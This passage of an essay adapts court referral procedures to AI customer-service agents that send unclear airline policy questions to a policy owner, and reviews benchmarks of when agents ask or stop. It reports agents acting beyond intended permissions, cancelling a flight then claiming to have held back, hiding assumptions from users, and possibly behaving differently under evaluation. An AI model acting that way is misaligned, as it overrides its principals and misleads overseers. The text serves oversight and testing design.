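The Court of Justice set strict conditions for suspending a national measure because the EU act behind it may be invalid in *Zuckerfabrik Süderdithmarschen* (1991), a dispute over a levy on sugar producers. The national court must have serious doubts about the EU act and must refer the question of its validity if the Court of Justice doesn't already have it. The case must be urgent, meaning that the applicant would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable damage. Purely financial loss does not normally count. The national court must consider the Union's interest in having its law applied, and if suspension would put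 Union money at risk, the national court can require a deposit or other security. In *Atlanta* (1995), the Court of Justice allowed interim orders that give an applicant something new, such as an import licence, under similar conditions.

In *Factortame* (1990), companies running Spanish-controlled fishing boats argued that British registration rules infringed their EU rights, but English law did not let judges suspend an Act of Parliament while the case was pending. The Court of Justice held that if a national rule is the only obstacle to interim relief, the national court must set that rule aside.

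These cases suggest that agents could have a limited power to protect the customer after referring a question. An agent could take a protective step if waiting would cause harm that is hard to undo, the step costs the organization little, and the organization can reverse it. The agent should not use this power to grant what is in dispute. For example, it could hold a seat, which keeps both outcomes possible, but it should not move the passenger, because that would decide the question until the ruling arrives.

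### Waiting, holding the seat or asking for speed

If the passenger's original flight leaves in five days and the policy owner usually answers within one, the agent can wait. It should tell the passenger when to expect an answer and what will happen if none comes. When a lawsuit is paused, the court file keeps a record of it. An agent's conversation may end, and another copy of the agent may handle the passenger's next message, so the booking record needs to show the pending question and anything the agent has promised.

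If the later flight is filling up, the agent should hold a seat on it and leave the original booking unchanged. The airline loses little unless another customer wants that seat. The agent could also take a refundable deposit from the passenger, much as a national court can require security. Selling the upgrade immediately is riskier because, even if the money is refundable, the passenger may cancel a hotel or book a train on the assumption that the flight change will follow. Before it calls a step reversible, the agent should check that the airline can restore the passenger's position as well as its own.

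The Court of Justice has two faster procedures for urgent questions. The expedited procedure is for exceptional urgency in any field, and the CJEU gives a serious and immediate danger to public health as an example. The urgent procedure is faster still, but it is limited to certain fields, such as asylum and criminal justice. The CJEU's example is a dispute over the custody of young children, where delay could permanently damage a child's relationship with a parent. Article 267, which Klages (2025) reproduces, also requires the Court to act "with the minimum of delay" when the case concerns someone who is detained.

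Neither large economic interests nor a large number of people affected justifies either procedure on its own. Similarly, the number of waiting passengers should affect a question's place in an airline's ordinary queue, but the urgent channel should be for losses that will become permanent before that queue can produce an answer. A question about a passenger whose family has postponed a funeral qualifies if the original flight leaves tonight, but one about an angry passenger with a flight next month does not.

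A judge who wants a quick ruling must explain the danger of waiting, mark the request clearly and keep it short. The agent should similarly say when the loss from waiting becomes permanent. Without that requirement, every agent would have a reason to mark its question urgent, and the urgent channel would soon be no faster than the ordinary one.

The passenger may give up before the owner replies. The Court of Justice doesn't answer hypothetical questions, so it needs to know when a case settles or a party withdraws. It recommends that a court with several cases on the same point join them before referring the question, so that the reference can continue if one case ends. A policy owner has no reason to avoid hypothetical questions if the problem will recur. The agent should report that this passenger has given up, which may reduce the urgency, and leave the question open for other passengers.

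### When the answer is a refusal

A policy owner may decline to answer or never reply. American federal courts face both possibilities, because state courts needn't accept certified questions and most have no deadline for deciding. Koehn Breland studied refusals between January 2000 and June 2023 in the three states whose highest courts declined most often.

| | Ohio | Nevada | Alabama |
|---|---|---|---|
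| Certification requests | 84 | 77 | 79 |
| Declined in full | 31% | 26% | 29% |
| Declined in part | 7% | 12% | 6% |
| Full refusals that came with reasons | 4 of 26 | 20 of 20 | 6 of 23 |

These rates aren't typical, since she chose the states for their refusals. She cites another study, covering 2010 to 2018, in which state courts declined 10% of the questions from two federal appeals courts and 30% of those from a third.

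Many refusals did the asking court little harm. Eleven of the requests that federal judges sent to Nevada's highest court raised essentially the same issues as cases already before it. The court decided those cases, then declined the eleven requests and pointed the judges to its new decisions. But this took two to three months, and nine months in another case. A policy owner's system should send each new ruling immediately to every agent waiting on the same point.

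Other refusals had causes the asker could have fixed. In *Scottsdale Insurance Co. v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Co.* (2014), the parties still disagreed about the underlying facts, and the Nevada court suggested that it might accept the questions later. In *In re Swan* (2016), the answer depended on whether a contract created a lien or an assignment. The bankruptcy court hadn't said which, so the Nevada court asked for a corrected order within sixty days. In *Arbino v. Johnson & Johnson* (2007), Ohio's court declined to rule on a statute because the plaintiff had discovered that it didn't apply to her. State courts also declined questions that were really about federal law. The equivalent for an agent is sending a question to the wrong policy owner, who should forward it.

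If a refusal comes without reasons, the asker can't tell what to fix. The Sixth Circuit complained in 1979 that certification was "worse than useless" if state courts denied its requests, because it only added delay. Koehn Breland proposes that state courts presume in favor of answering suitable questions, explain their refusals, meet a deadline and let the federal court amend its order quickly. An airline could easily adopt all four for its policy owners. Requiring a reason matters most, because an agent told "already answered" or "missing fact" can act on that without further help.

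The asker also shouldn't infer anything about the right answer from a refusal. In one case, Nevada's highest court withdrew its acceptance of a question about homeowners' association liens, and the federal trial court then followed a prediction by the Ninth Circuit. Five months later, the Nevada court declined to follow that prediction in another case, but the parties to the first case remained bound by a decision that conflicted with Nevada law.

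### What the agent should do without an answer

A federal court that gets no answer has to predict one and decide the case. An agent could do the same, but its copies might predict different answers, so the organization should choose a default in advance.

Always refusing the customer rewards the airline for its own silence, even if it looks cautious. The airline wrote the unclear policy and controls how fast the owner replies, and it may earn money when a passenger gives up. Courts often read an unclear standard contract against the party that wrote it, partly for reasons like these. But if the agent always allowed the request, passengers could profit by inventing doubts and waiting for the deadline to pass. The airline can limit that risk by applying the default only where the agent's checks have found a real doubt.

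A reasonable instruction would distinguish actions by their consequences:

If the policy owner declines to rule and gives a reason, the agent should act on that reason. If the owner gives no reason or misses the deadline, the agent should pass the case to a person with authority to decide it. If nobody can decide in time, the agent should choose the reading that favors the customer, but only if the organization can reverse the action and the action costs less than the limit set for this policy. Otherwise, the agent should leave things as they are and tell the customer how to challenge the outcome.

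If the limit were $250, the airline's agent would allow a $200 flight change, as long as the airline could still move the passenger back. An agent waiting for an answer about deleting a file would leave the file in place. If the question is whether a policy is valid, the default should never let the agent grant something the policy forbids.

The agent may have to allow the change even if it thinks the less generous reading is more likely to be right. This is consistent with the earlier point that an agent shouldn't use its own estimate of losses to decide what a policy permits, because the policy owner approved the default beforehand and the agent is following that instruction.

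When the policy owner doesn't answer a referral, the agent should record the outcome as a default. Otherwise, after fifty unanswered referrals, another agent could find fifty allowed changes and mistake them for a settled interpretation.

### Whom the answer binds

A preliminary ruling binds the court that asked for it, and a short reasoned order has the same force. An American state court's answer to a certified question likewise binds the federal court that asked it and the parties. An agent must therefore apply a ruling it disagrees with, including one that rejects the answer the agent proposed.

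The Court of Justice stated in *Wünsche* (1986) that new considerations that might lead to a different answer can justify a second reference, but that the asking court may not use one to dispute the validity of the first ruling.

That limit is harder for agents to respect than for judges. A court remembers what it has already argued, but a new copy of an agent may mistake the same argument for a new one. If a passenger points out that upgraded customers have paid the full economy price, each copy might treat this as a good reason to reopen the question. The stored ruling should therefore list the arguments the owner considered. An agent could then refer the question again if it found a conflicting promise on the airline's website, but not if another passenger repeated the point about price.

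Other courts of last instance must either follow an existing ruling or refer again. An organization can be stricter and require all its agents to follow the ruling, including those that could have chosen whether to refer the question. An agent that thinks a ruling is wrong or doesn't fit a new situation can send it back to the owner, but should meanwhile keep applying it wherever it clearly covers the case.

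The policy owner can change a ruling, but should give the new one a date and mark the old one as withdrawn. If both remain in the store without dates, agents will find a conflict and refer the question again.

### Making a ruling usable

A useful entry for the upgrade ruling would contain the question, the answer in one sentence, the reasons, the owner's name, the date and the version of the clause the owner interpreted. It should also list cases the ruling leaves open, such as upgrades a passenger bought long before asking to change flights. The CJEU asks judges to cite cases by a standard identifier, and an organization's rulings need one too, so that an agent can record which ruling it applied.

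The CJEU also asks national courts to send it their final decisions and explain what effect the ruling had. Similar reports from agents would help a policy owner even more, because agents may all misread a ruling in the same way. If the owner rules that the ban covers upgraded tickets and the next ten reports show agents refusing to upgrade tickets, the owner can correct the wording immediately.

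Only the owner, or someone acting for the owner, should be able to add or change an entry. Passengers will sometimes claim that "the airline has already said this is fine", and an agent that stored such claims as entries would let passengers change the policy.

### Agents that learn from corrections

*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can use feedback to improve their understanding of a policy. It used the airline and retail benchmark from which the upgrade example comes, where some of the expected answers contradict the written policies. The usual response is to correct those answers, but *PolicyBank* treated them as what the company really wanted and the policies as badly worded.

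Under one airline clause, travel insurance gives a full refund if the customer cancels for "health or weather reasons", but the expected answers also allow refunds for other reasons, such as a conflict at work. Another gap concerned compensation for delays, where Cao's audit found the same conflict. The researchers found four such gaps, affecting seven airline tasks and three retail tasks. They wrote three variations of each task: one simpler, one with a different customer or product, and one with extra complications.

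PolicyBank stores an entry for each kind of action an agent can take, such as cancelling a booking with insurance. The entry lists when the action is relevant, what to check, who is eligible, how to proceed and how the correct rule differs from the written one. The customer-service agent looks up entries during the conversation. Afterwards, a second model reads the transcript and a developer's feedback, then adds an entry, revises one or leaves the store unchanged. In the test, variations of a task came immediately after the original, which showed whether a single correction carried over to similar cases.

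| Model and domain | No memory | Best earlier memory system | PolicyBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, airline | 1% | 23% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, airline | 30% | 45% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, retail | 31% | 64% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, retail | 47% | 45% | 78% |

The figures are average success rates on the variations. The scores without memory are low partly because the researchers looked for gaps in tasks that leading models consistently failed. Two of the three earlier memory systems learned only from successful attempts, and they gave little or no improvement. An organization therefore can't expect agents to learn a policy's intended meaning by imitating old, uncorrected transcripts.

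The kind of feedback made a large difference. Choi and colleagues compared several kinds using Gemini 3 Pro on the airline variations:

| Feedback | Success on one attempt | Success on all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None, without memory | 1% | 0% |
| Pass or fail | 31% | 0% |
| Pass or fail, and what the agent should have done | 74% | 48% |
| The exact clarification of the policy | 90% | 87% |

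The paper's headline figure is that PolicyBank closes up to 82% of the gap to a human expert, which comes from comparing the 74% and 90% with the 1% baseline. For a policy owner, the last column matters more. Explaining the right action produced an agent that was usually right but often inconsistent, while stating the rule precisely made it right on all four attempts in most tasks. A policy owner who replies "yes, go ahead" gives the agent little more than a pass mark, and adding a sentence that states the rule could help a great deal.

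Corrections can also go too far. After feedback on one insurance case, the second model broadened the refund rule so much that the agent allowed a voluntary cancellation it should have refused. A later correction narrowed the rule to unforeseen reasons. The researchers' own clarifications have a similar problem. In one place they extend the insurance to "legitimate unforeseen circumstances", and in another to any reason the customer states. A passenger who changes their mind would get a refund under the second version but probably not under the first.

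The PolicyBank experiment shows that agents can learn a correction and apply it to similar cases. It doesn't show that they can work out what a policy owner wants, because the feedback came from an answer key that may contain mistakes. The developer who gives feedback in PolicyBank might not have authority over the policy. An organization that uses such a system should have the policy owner approve each entry before other agents rely on it.

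### Storing rulings or amending the text

Rewriting the policy is the alternative to a growing store of rulings. When revising ambiguous rules, He and colleagues use entropy to measure disagreement among their model interpreters. Entropy is zero when every interpreter gives the same answer and highest when the answers divide evenly. In the invented panel from earlier, 13 of 24 answers applied the ban to upgraded passengers, an entropy of almost 1 bit. If a clearer clause produced 23 matching answers out of 24, the entropy would fall to about 0.25 bits.

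A clause with the opposite meaning could reduce the entropy just as much. "The ban ends when a passenger upgrades" is as clear as "The ban continues after an upgrade", so the airline can't use the measure to choose between them. The policy owner should choose the meaning first. The airline can then use the panel to test whether its draft conveys that meaning, including in cases the owner didn't have in mind.

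Storing a ruling is faster, since the owner can publish it without getting the whole policy approved. The entry also preserves the facts and reasons, which help an agent decide whether the ruling covers a slightly different case. He et al. point out that the written principles used to train AI models usually lack such a record of what their drafters meant. But an agent has to find the right entry, and human staff and passengers may never see it. In the PolicyBank experiment, an agent that looked up entries did only slightly worse than one given all of them, though the store was small.

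Amending the policy's text puts the answer where everyone will read it. It also prevents contradictions like the one in τ³-bench, where corrections to individual cases left one unchanged clause with opposite expected answers. But a new sentence can create new ambiguities, and a policy with a sentence for every odd case becomes hard to use.

The two methods also affect existing customers differently. A ruling explains what the policy already meant, so it applies to tickets the airline has already sold. An amendment normally applies from a stated date. If the owner wants to end a practice that the old wording reasonably allowed, an amendment is the more honest choice, and passengers who bought under the old wording should keep its benefit.

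For the upgrade question, the airline should publish the ruling to its agents on the day the owner gives it. Because the question comes up often and passengers need to know the answer before they buy, the airline should also add a sentence to the policy at the next revision. It should keep the stored ruling available for its reasoning, with a note that the new sentence replaces it for later tickets. A ruling about a cello in a basic economy seat can stay in the store without a change to the policy.

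## Testing whether the agent asks when it should

An organization can test whether its agent follows its written referral instructions by giving the agent some cases that need a ruling and some that don't, and recording when it asks for one. The agent's model also comes with guidance from its developer, so the organization should check what that guidance requires before running the test.

### What developers tell their models

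On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it wants models to use good judgment when their instructions don't address a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version with the previous one. By Mowshowitz's account, a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of its instructions and try to cover all the possibilities when a request is ambiguous. It should check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and seek clarification "as needed" or offer a safer alternative. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) told models to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

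Letting the model decide when it needs clarification is closer to the discretion of an American federal judge than to the European duty to refer. A model that finds nothing unclear therefore has no reason to ask.

In a more demanding passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, and applies the same approach to developers' instructions. An agent that guessed the purpose of an airline's ban and acted on the guess would be doing much the same. OpenAI also added a note against getting around restrictions by indirect action, but that would rule out the upgrade only if the ban covers upgraded passengers, which is unclear.

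In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic also generally favors "good values and judgment over strict rules", and wants its model Claude to find the best action in situations that rules fail to anticipate.

An organization that wants a firm duty to refer should therefore write that rule itself. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* leaves room for one, since it describes a chain of command that includes applicable instructions from developers and users. But the organization can't assume that a model will comply. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". During 2026, AI laboratories also disclosed incidents in which agents took their instructions to permit more than anyone had intended.

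### Two errors and a paired test

An agent can decide a case that it should have referred (a missed referral) or refer a case that it should have decided (a needless referral). The missed-referral rate is the share of ambiguous cases in which the agent doesn't ask, and the needless-referral rate is the share of clear cases in which it does.

An agent can avoid every missed referral by referring everything, or every needless referral by referring nothing, so measuring only one of these rates is misleading. In a paired test, each pair contains an ambiguous case and a clear case that are otherwise as similar as possible, and the agent passes only if it asks about the ambiguous case and acts on the clear one. An agent that always asks, or never does, passes no pairs. One that asks at random with probability *q* passes *q*(1 − *q*) of them on average, which is at most 25%.

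### Data-science tasks with a detail removed

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell et al., 2026) built such pairs from data-science competitions. In 51 pairs, the ambiguous version hid which quantity the agent had to predict. One original task asked for the number of bicycles rented each hour and supplied a column called "count". For the ambiguous version, the researchers renamed that column "val_1", added a false one called "val_2" and told the agent to predict the "value". The false column contained the same numbers in a different order, so the agent couldn't easily identify it from the data.

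In the other 61 pairs, the agent knew what to predict but not how the competition would score its predictions. For example, it had to detect cacti in aerial photographs without knowing whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers.

When the five models had no one to ask, they predicted the wrong quantity in 39% to 63% of the first group of tasks. They had often noticed the ambiguity. Gemini 3 Flash mentioned it while working in 64% of the scored runs, but never told the user in its final answer that it had made an assumption the user might want to change. An organization therefore can't assume that an agent will raise a doubt just because the doubt appears in its reasoning.

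The researchers then let the agent ask one question before it started work. In the permissive version of the instructions, they told the agent that it could ask. In the conservative version, they added that it should ask only if the prompt and data didn't settle the matter, and that there was a penalty for unnecessary questions.

| Model and missing detail | Permissive: asks on ambiguous / clear tasks | Conservative: asks on ambiguous / clear tasks |
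|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, quantity to predict | 98% / 51% | 94% / 0% |
| GPT-5.4, quantity to predict | 94% / 65% | 33% / 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, quantity to predict | 100% / 100% | 67% / 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, scoring method | 100% / 33% | 70% / 0% |
| GPT-5.4, scoring method | 100% / 87% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, scoring method | 100% / 100% | 5% / 5% |

With the conservative instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro got a nearly perfect result when the quantity was missing. A few sentences in the instructions moved GPT-5.4 from always asking about a missing scoring method to never asking. Stoisser and colleagues conclude that wording changes how often a model asks without making it reliably better at recognizing when it should.

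The 0% is less damning than it looks, because GPT-5.4 may have thought it could infer the scoring method, in which case not asking followed the conservative instruction. Without any chance to ask, it worked towards the intended method in 72% of those tasks, compared with 27% when it had to guess the quantity. But an agent could miss the upgrade question in the same way. Two unlabelled columns are an obvious gap, but an agent with a plausible default may not notice that anything is missing.

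Most of the needless questions were easy to recognize. On clear tasks with a missing-quantity counterpart, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions under the permissive instruction were about style preferences. An organization could screen out many of these by rejecting any referral that doesn't give two readings and the action the agent would take under each.

### Agents that act first

In Ambig-DS, the agent asked before it started. A customer-service agent may discover the problem halfway through a case, after it has changed something. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. One task in each pair was ready to carry out. The other had one change to the request, the data or the tools that meant the agent should stop and either refuse or ask. The reasons for stopping included missing information, conflicting instructions,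 a failed tool and a risk that emerged during the work.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting both halves right in 59.5% of pairs, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but in only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

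The two leaders had different weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out and stopped correctly in 65.4% of the others. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 76.5% and 79.0%. An airline worried about unauthorized changes would prefer Claude, and one whose policy owner is overworked might prefer Gemini, so a single score isn't enough to choose between them.

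Conflicting instructions, the category most like the upgrade question, were among the hardest for the models. They completed about 90% of the consistent versions but stopped in only 41% of the contradictory ones. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result in this category, at 68.6% of pairs, while GPT-5.4 scored 18.8%.

The models were no more careful when their actions would change something. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved changes, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. An organization therefore can't rely on an agent to ask more readily before an irreversible act. The organization has to tell the agent which acts need more caution, or block those acts in software.

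Liu and colleagues checked both the agent's actions and its final message. The combinations correspond to different ways a referral can go wrong:

| What the agent did when it should have stopped | Share of runs | Equivalent for a referral |
|---|---|---|
| Took no action, and refused or asked | 59.9% | Asks the policy owner before acting |
| Took no action, but didn't say it was stopping | 17.8% | The case stalls and the owner never receives the question |
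| Acted, and didn't refuse or ask | 19.7% | Decides alone |
| Acted, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% | Changes the booking, then refers the question as if it were still open |

The behavior in the last row is the rarest and the most dangerous. In one task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. A test that checked only the agent's messages could count this as a success.

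Models that got better at ordinary tasks didn't reliably get better at stopping. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly at stopping, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks and worse at stopping. An organization should therefore repeat its test whenever it changes the model, even if the new one is more capable.

### Rewarding questions that help

Developers can also train a model to ask better questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to watch a customer-service agent and decide, after each tool call, whether to ask the customer something.

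The reward measures how much the customer's answer helps the small model predict what the customer wants. During training, the researchers know the true goal. They take the average log-probability the model gives each token (roughly, each word) of that goal after the answer, and subtract the same average calculated before the question. If each token's probability rises from 50% to 60%, the reward is ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18. Not asking earns zero, and a distracting exchange can earn a negative reward.

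This reward is largest where the model had given the true goal a low probability, including cases where it was confidently wrong. Unlike an instruction to ask when in doubt, it therefore encourages the model to ask where its guesses tend to fail, even when it is confident.

The researchers trained the small model on retail conversations from τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark used in the airline example, and tested it on new retail tasks and on airline tasks. Across five agents, the small model raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% and added only 0.3 steps to a conversation. An untrained model several times its size asked about twice as many questions and slightly lowered the success rate.

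A gain of 3.7 points is small, but there may have been little room for a larger one. For one of the five agents, the researchers also tried stating the customer's full intent at the start. Its success rate rose from 15.4% to 18%, barely more than the 17.8% it reached with the trained questioner. Asking the customer questions would not have prevented most of that agent's failures.

When Deng and colleagues rewarded the same agent for questions that another model judged to be good, its success rate on airline tasks fell from 14.3% to 8.0%. The information-based reward raised it from 14.3% to 17.3%. There were only 50 airline tasks, but the result is a reason not to grade an agent's referrals on how sensible they sound.

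An organization could adapt the method by using its past rulings as the true answers. A question would then earn a reward if the policy owner's reply made the correct ruling easier to predict. The organization would have to subtract a penalty for the owner's time, because under the original reward, asking any question that helps at all scores higher than not asking.

### What carries over to policies

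Most of these tests concern a missing fact or an unclear goal. The person who set the task knows the answer and can usually give it in a few words. When an agent is unsure what a policy means, the text may be complete but contain two clauses that conflict, and the policy owner may not have an answer yet. Any conclusion about referrals drawn from these results is therefore an inference.

Some findings should also hold for doubts about policy, because they don't depend on what the agent is unsure about. Changing the wording can cut the rate of asking from 100% to 0%, agents may notice a problem without mentioning it, and a model that is good at tasks may be bad at stopping. The measured rates probably won't carry over, because a 94% score for spotting two unlabelled columns is little evidence that an agent will spot a conflict between fare rules.

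The scoring needs to change too. Liu and colleagues count a refusal as a correct way to stop, which is reasonable when the task is defective. But an agent that refuses the passenger's flight change has applied the ban, and so decided the question it should have referred. Asking the passenger for clarification doesn't count as a referral either. The returns experiment and the audit of the airline benchmark described earlier used unclear policies, but measured what agents decided, not whether they would have asked a policy owner.

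### Why most referrals can be needless

Paired tests contain equal numbers of ambiguous and clear cases, but in real work clear cases are usually far more common. Suppose 30 of an airline's next 1,000 cases are ambiguous. An agent that asks in 94% of the ambiguous cases and 5% of the clear ones will ask about roughly 28 of the 30 and 49 of the other 970. The policy owner will receive about 77 questions, and only 28 of them will have needed an answer.

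The same agent would look excellent in a paired test, where about 95% of its questions would be about ambiguous cases. In the airline's real work the figure is 37%, even though the agent is no worse, because there are 32 clear cases for every ambiguous one.

The next table applies several pairs of rates to the same 1,000 cases. Stoisser and colleagues measured the first, third and fourth pairs when the quantity to predict was missing.

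| Asks on ambiguous / clear cases | Referrals | Referrals that were needed | Ambiguous cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% / 0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, conservative) | 28 | 28 | 2 |
| 94% / 5% | 77 | 28 | 2 |
| 98% / 51% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, permissive) | 524 | 29 | 1 |
| 33% / 4% (GPT-5.4, conservative) | 49 | 10 | 20 |

Moving from the first row to the third catches one more ambiguous case but adds about 495 needless questions. The first row may also understate the number of needless questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked no questions on 51 clear tasks, but a model that asks on 5% of clear tasks would do the same about 7% of the time. A test this small can't reliably distinguish the first row from the second.

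The airline can reduce needless referrals without making the agent less willing to ask. Suppose it runs the multi-model check described earlier on every question before the owner sees it, and the check removes 80% of the needless questions and 5% of the needed ones. The owner then receives about 37 questions, 27 of them needed. Many of the needless questions will also be repeats, so one short ruling that the rule means what it appears to mean can prevent a whole series of them.

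### A test on the organization's own policy

An airline can build its test from questions that have already caused trouble. Good sources are past referrals, conflicting decisions in the transcripts and an audit of the policy's clauses. For each question, it should write three versions of the same case:

1. The agent receives the policy as it stands, and should refer the question.
2. The agent also receives a ruling that the ban continues after an upgrade, and should refuse the flight change.
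3. The agent also receives a ruling that the ban ends with the upgrade, and should allow the change.

The versions differ only in the ruling, so an agent that has learned to ask about every upgrade will fail the second and third. An agent that always refuses or always allows will fail two of the three.

These clear versions are easier than much of the agent's real work, because a ruling answers the exact question. So the airline should add a random sample of ordinary conversations to estimate how often the agent refers clear cases in practice. It should also include far-fetched arguments from passengers, such as the claim that moving a flight by one hour isn't a change.

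The policy owner shouldn't decide alone which cases are ambiguous. Someone who wrote a clause knows what they meant by it and may think the wording makes that clear. It is better to give several experienced staff only the policy text and ask each of them separately what they would do in each case. If they disagree about what the clause means, the case belongs in the ambiguous group.

The agent should take the test with its normal instructions and tools, in a simulated booking system, and with a working way to reach the policy owner. The airline shouldn't tell the agent it's being tested. An airline can't be sure that every model treats side effects as real when a task looks like an evaluation, though Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI wants its models to do so. Replaying old conversations makes the test harder to recognize.

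To pass an ambiguous case, the agent must send the question to the policy owner before it changes the booking or refuses the passenger. The question must identify the clause in doubt. The airline should check the order of events in the system's log instead of relying on the agent's account. It should also run each case several times, since an agent may ask on one attempt and not on the next.

If the airline rewrites the referral instruction to improve the results, it needs new cases for the final test. Otherwise the new wording may work only on the cases used to tune it.

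### Pass marks

The pass marks should depend on the consequences of each type of error. The airline can base the mark for needless referrals on how much time the policy owner has to answer questions. If the owner can answer 60 questions for every 1,000 cases and 28 of them will be needed, that leaves time for 32 needless ones, so the agent may refer at most 3.3% of the 970 clear cases.

The acceptable rate of missed referrals depends on how much harm a wrong decision causes. Suppose 30 of 1,000 cases are ambiguous, the agent guesses wrongly in half of the ambiguous cases it fails to refer, and each wrong booking decision costs $200. If the agent fails to refer 10% of the ambiguous cases, the expected loss is about $300. If each wrong decision cost $20,000, the miss rate would have to fall to 0.1% to keep the expected loss the same.

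A test also has to be large enough to show that the agent meets its mark. The last column below gives the number of ambiguous cases the agent must handle without a miss before the airline can be 95% confident that it meets the mark. The marks are illustrative.

| What the agent does | Highest acceptable rate of missed referrals | Highest acceptable rate of needless referrals | Ambiguous cases needed, with no misses |
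|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies that a supervisor checks | 30% | 2% | 9 |
| Changes bookings | 10% | 3% | 29 |
| Cancels tickets for suspected fraud | 1% | 10% | 299 |

The test can continue after one miss, but it needs more cases. For the agent that changes bookings, the airline would need 46 ambiguous cases with at most one miss.

These numbers hold only if the cases are independent, and ten versions of the upgrade question are not. Cao's audit found only 15 gaps in the whole airline policy, so an airline may not have 29 distinct questions to test, let alone 299. It can borrow questions from its other policies, but the result will then depend partly on how similar those policies are.

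No practical test is large enough for the most serious acts. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 ambiguous cases without a miss. An organization should have its software block an agent from permanently deleting customer records until a person approves the deletion, even if the agent has passed a test with 50 ambiguous cases.

The airline needs less proof that needless referrals are rare before it deploys the agent, because the policy owner sees every one and will soon complain if there are too many. Nobody automatically sees a missed referral, so the test has to be strictest about those.

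## Recording and reviewing decisions not to refer

A test before deployment covers only the cases somebody thought to include. After deployment, the agent decides alone in each conversation whether it has to ask, and the policy owner sees only the questions it sends. Similarly, a court of last instance judges for itself whether one of the three *CILFIT* exceptions frees it from the duty to refer, and the Court of Justice can't rule on the questions that court decides not to refer.

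One easy check is to count referrals. Hilpold notes that courts in Estonia, Croatia, Luxembourg and Malta each sent a single reference in 2025, against 110 from Italy, and doubts that each of those four countries had only one question that deserved an answer. That doubt is probably justified, but the count can't prove it, because the four countries are small and questions about one asylum directive raised Italy's total. Similarly, an airline's agent that sent no questions last month may have had none to send. Somebody has to review the cases it decided alone, and the reviewer needs to know why it didn't ask.

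The Court of Justice has dealt with this problem mainly by requiring national courts to explain their decisions not to refer. None of the judgments and commentaries below discusses AI, so applying them to agents is an inference.

### *Remling*

A Moroccan man whose wife and children are Dutch nationals living in the Netherlands applied for a residence permit. The authorities refused because he already had one in Spain. A district court dismissed his challenge, and he appealed to the Dutch Council of State. He pointed to differences in national case-law about who had to prove what, and asked for a reference to the Court of Justice.

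The Council thought existing EU rulings made the answer clear. It planned to dismiss the appeal with a standard text: the appeal did not justify setting aside the judgment, no further reasons were necessary, and no question needed an answer in the interests of legal uniformity. Dutch law allows such summary reasons in immigration cases. The Council's immigration chamber gave 11,047 judgments on the merits from 2020 to 2023, 85% of them with summary reasons. The Council said it always examined the appeal in full, even when its judgment didn't show this. It argued that explaining every refusal to refer would take too long, especially since some requests for a reference also came without reasons.

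On 24 March 2026 the Court of Justice ruled against this practice. A court that relies on an exception must set out "specifically and concretely" why it applies. It may still write a short judgment, but it cannot merely confirm that the case meets the national conditions for summary reasons.

The amount of explanation depends on the exception. The last column adapts the Court's guidance for an agent.

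| Ground for not referring | What a court should write | What an agent could write |
|---|---|---|
| The question is irrelevant | Usually a brief explanation | What it would do under each answer |
| A ruling answers a materially identical question | A reference to the ruling may be enough | The ruling's identifier |
| Case-law settles the point, but the issues are not identical | Possibly a fuller explanation | The identifier, and why the ruling extends to this case |
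| The answer is obvious | Usually a fuller explanation, including why other courts of last instance and the Court of Justice would find it equally obvious | The rival reading, why it fails, and why the policy owner would agree |

A court of last instance may adopt the lower court's reasons if it says so expressly and the lower court explained why an exception applied. These conditions matter because the Council had admitted that it might use summary wording even where the lower court had ignored a request for a reference. It had also said that it might reach the lower court's result on different grounds, and a reader could not have known when it did so.

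The duty to give reasons for not referring applies even if nobody asked for a reference. It applies once a party relies on EU law, and also where the court has the power or obligation to raise the EU point itself. The Court of Justice explained that a reference is a dialogue between courts and doesn't depend on the parties. A court can still dismiss a case on purely procedural grounds without going through the exceptions to the duty to refer.

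An airline should adopt the rule about requests in particular, but broaden it. Passengers don't know that a policy owner exists, so they will rarely ask the agent to consult one. The agent should have to explain why it didn't refer a question whenever someone raises another reading of the policy or it notices one on its own.

### Filters that end a case early

In *KUBERA*, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 15 October 2024* (2024), a company had bought 87,600 cans of Red Bull in Türkiye and shipped them to Slovenia. Customs officers detained the cans while Red Bull went to court to protect its intellectual property. The company argued that the EU regulation on such detentions did not cover goods that the rights owner had made itself.

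It lost and applied to the Slovenian Supreme Court for permission to appeal. That court grants permission only for questions that matter to legal certainty or to the uniform application or development of the law. The court believed it didn't have to consider a reference at this stage, and it normally refused permission with a general statement that the conditions were not met.

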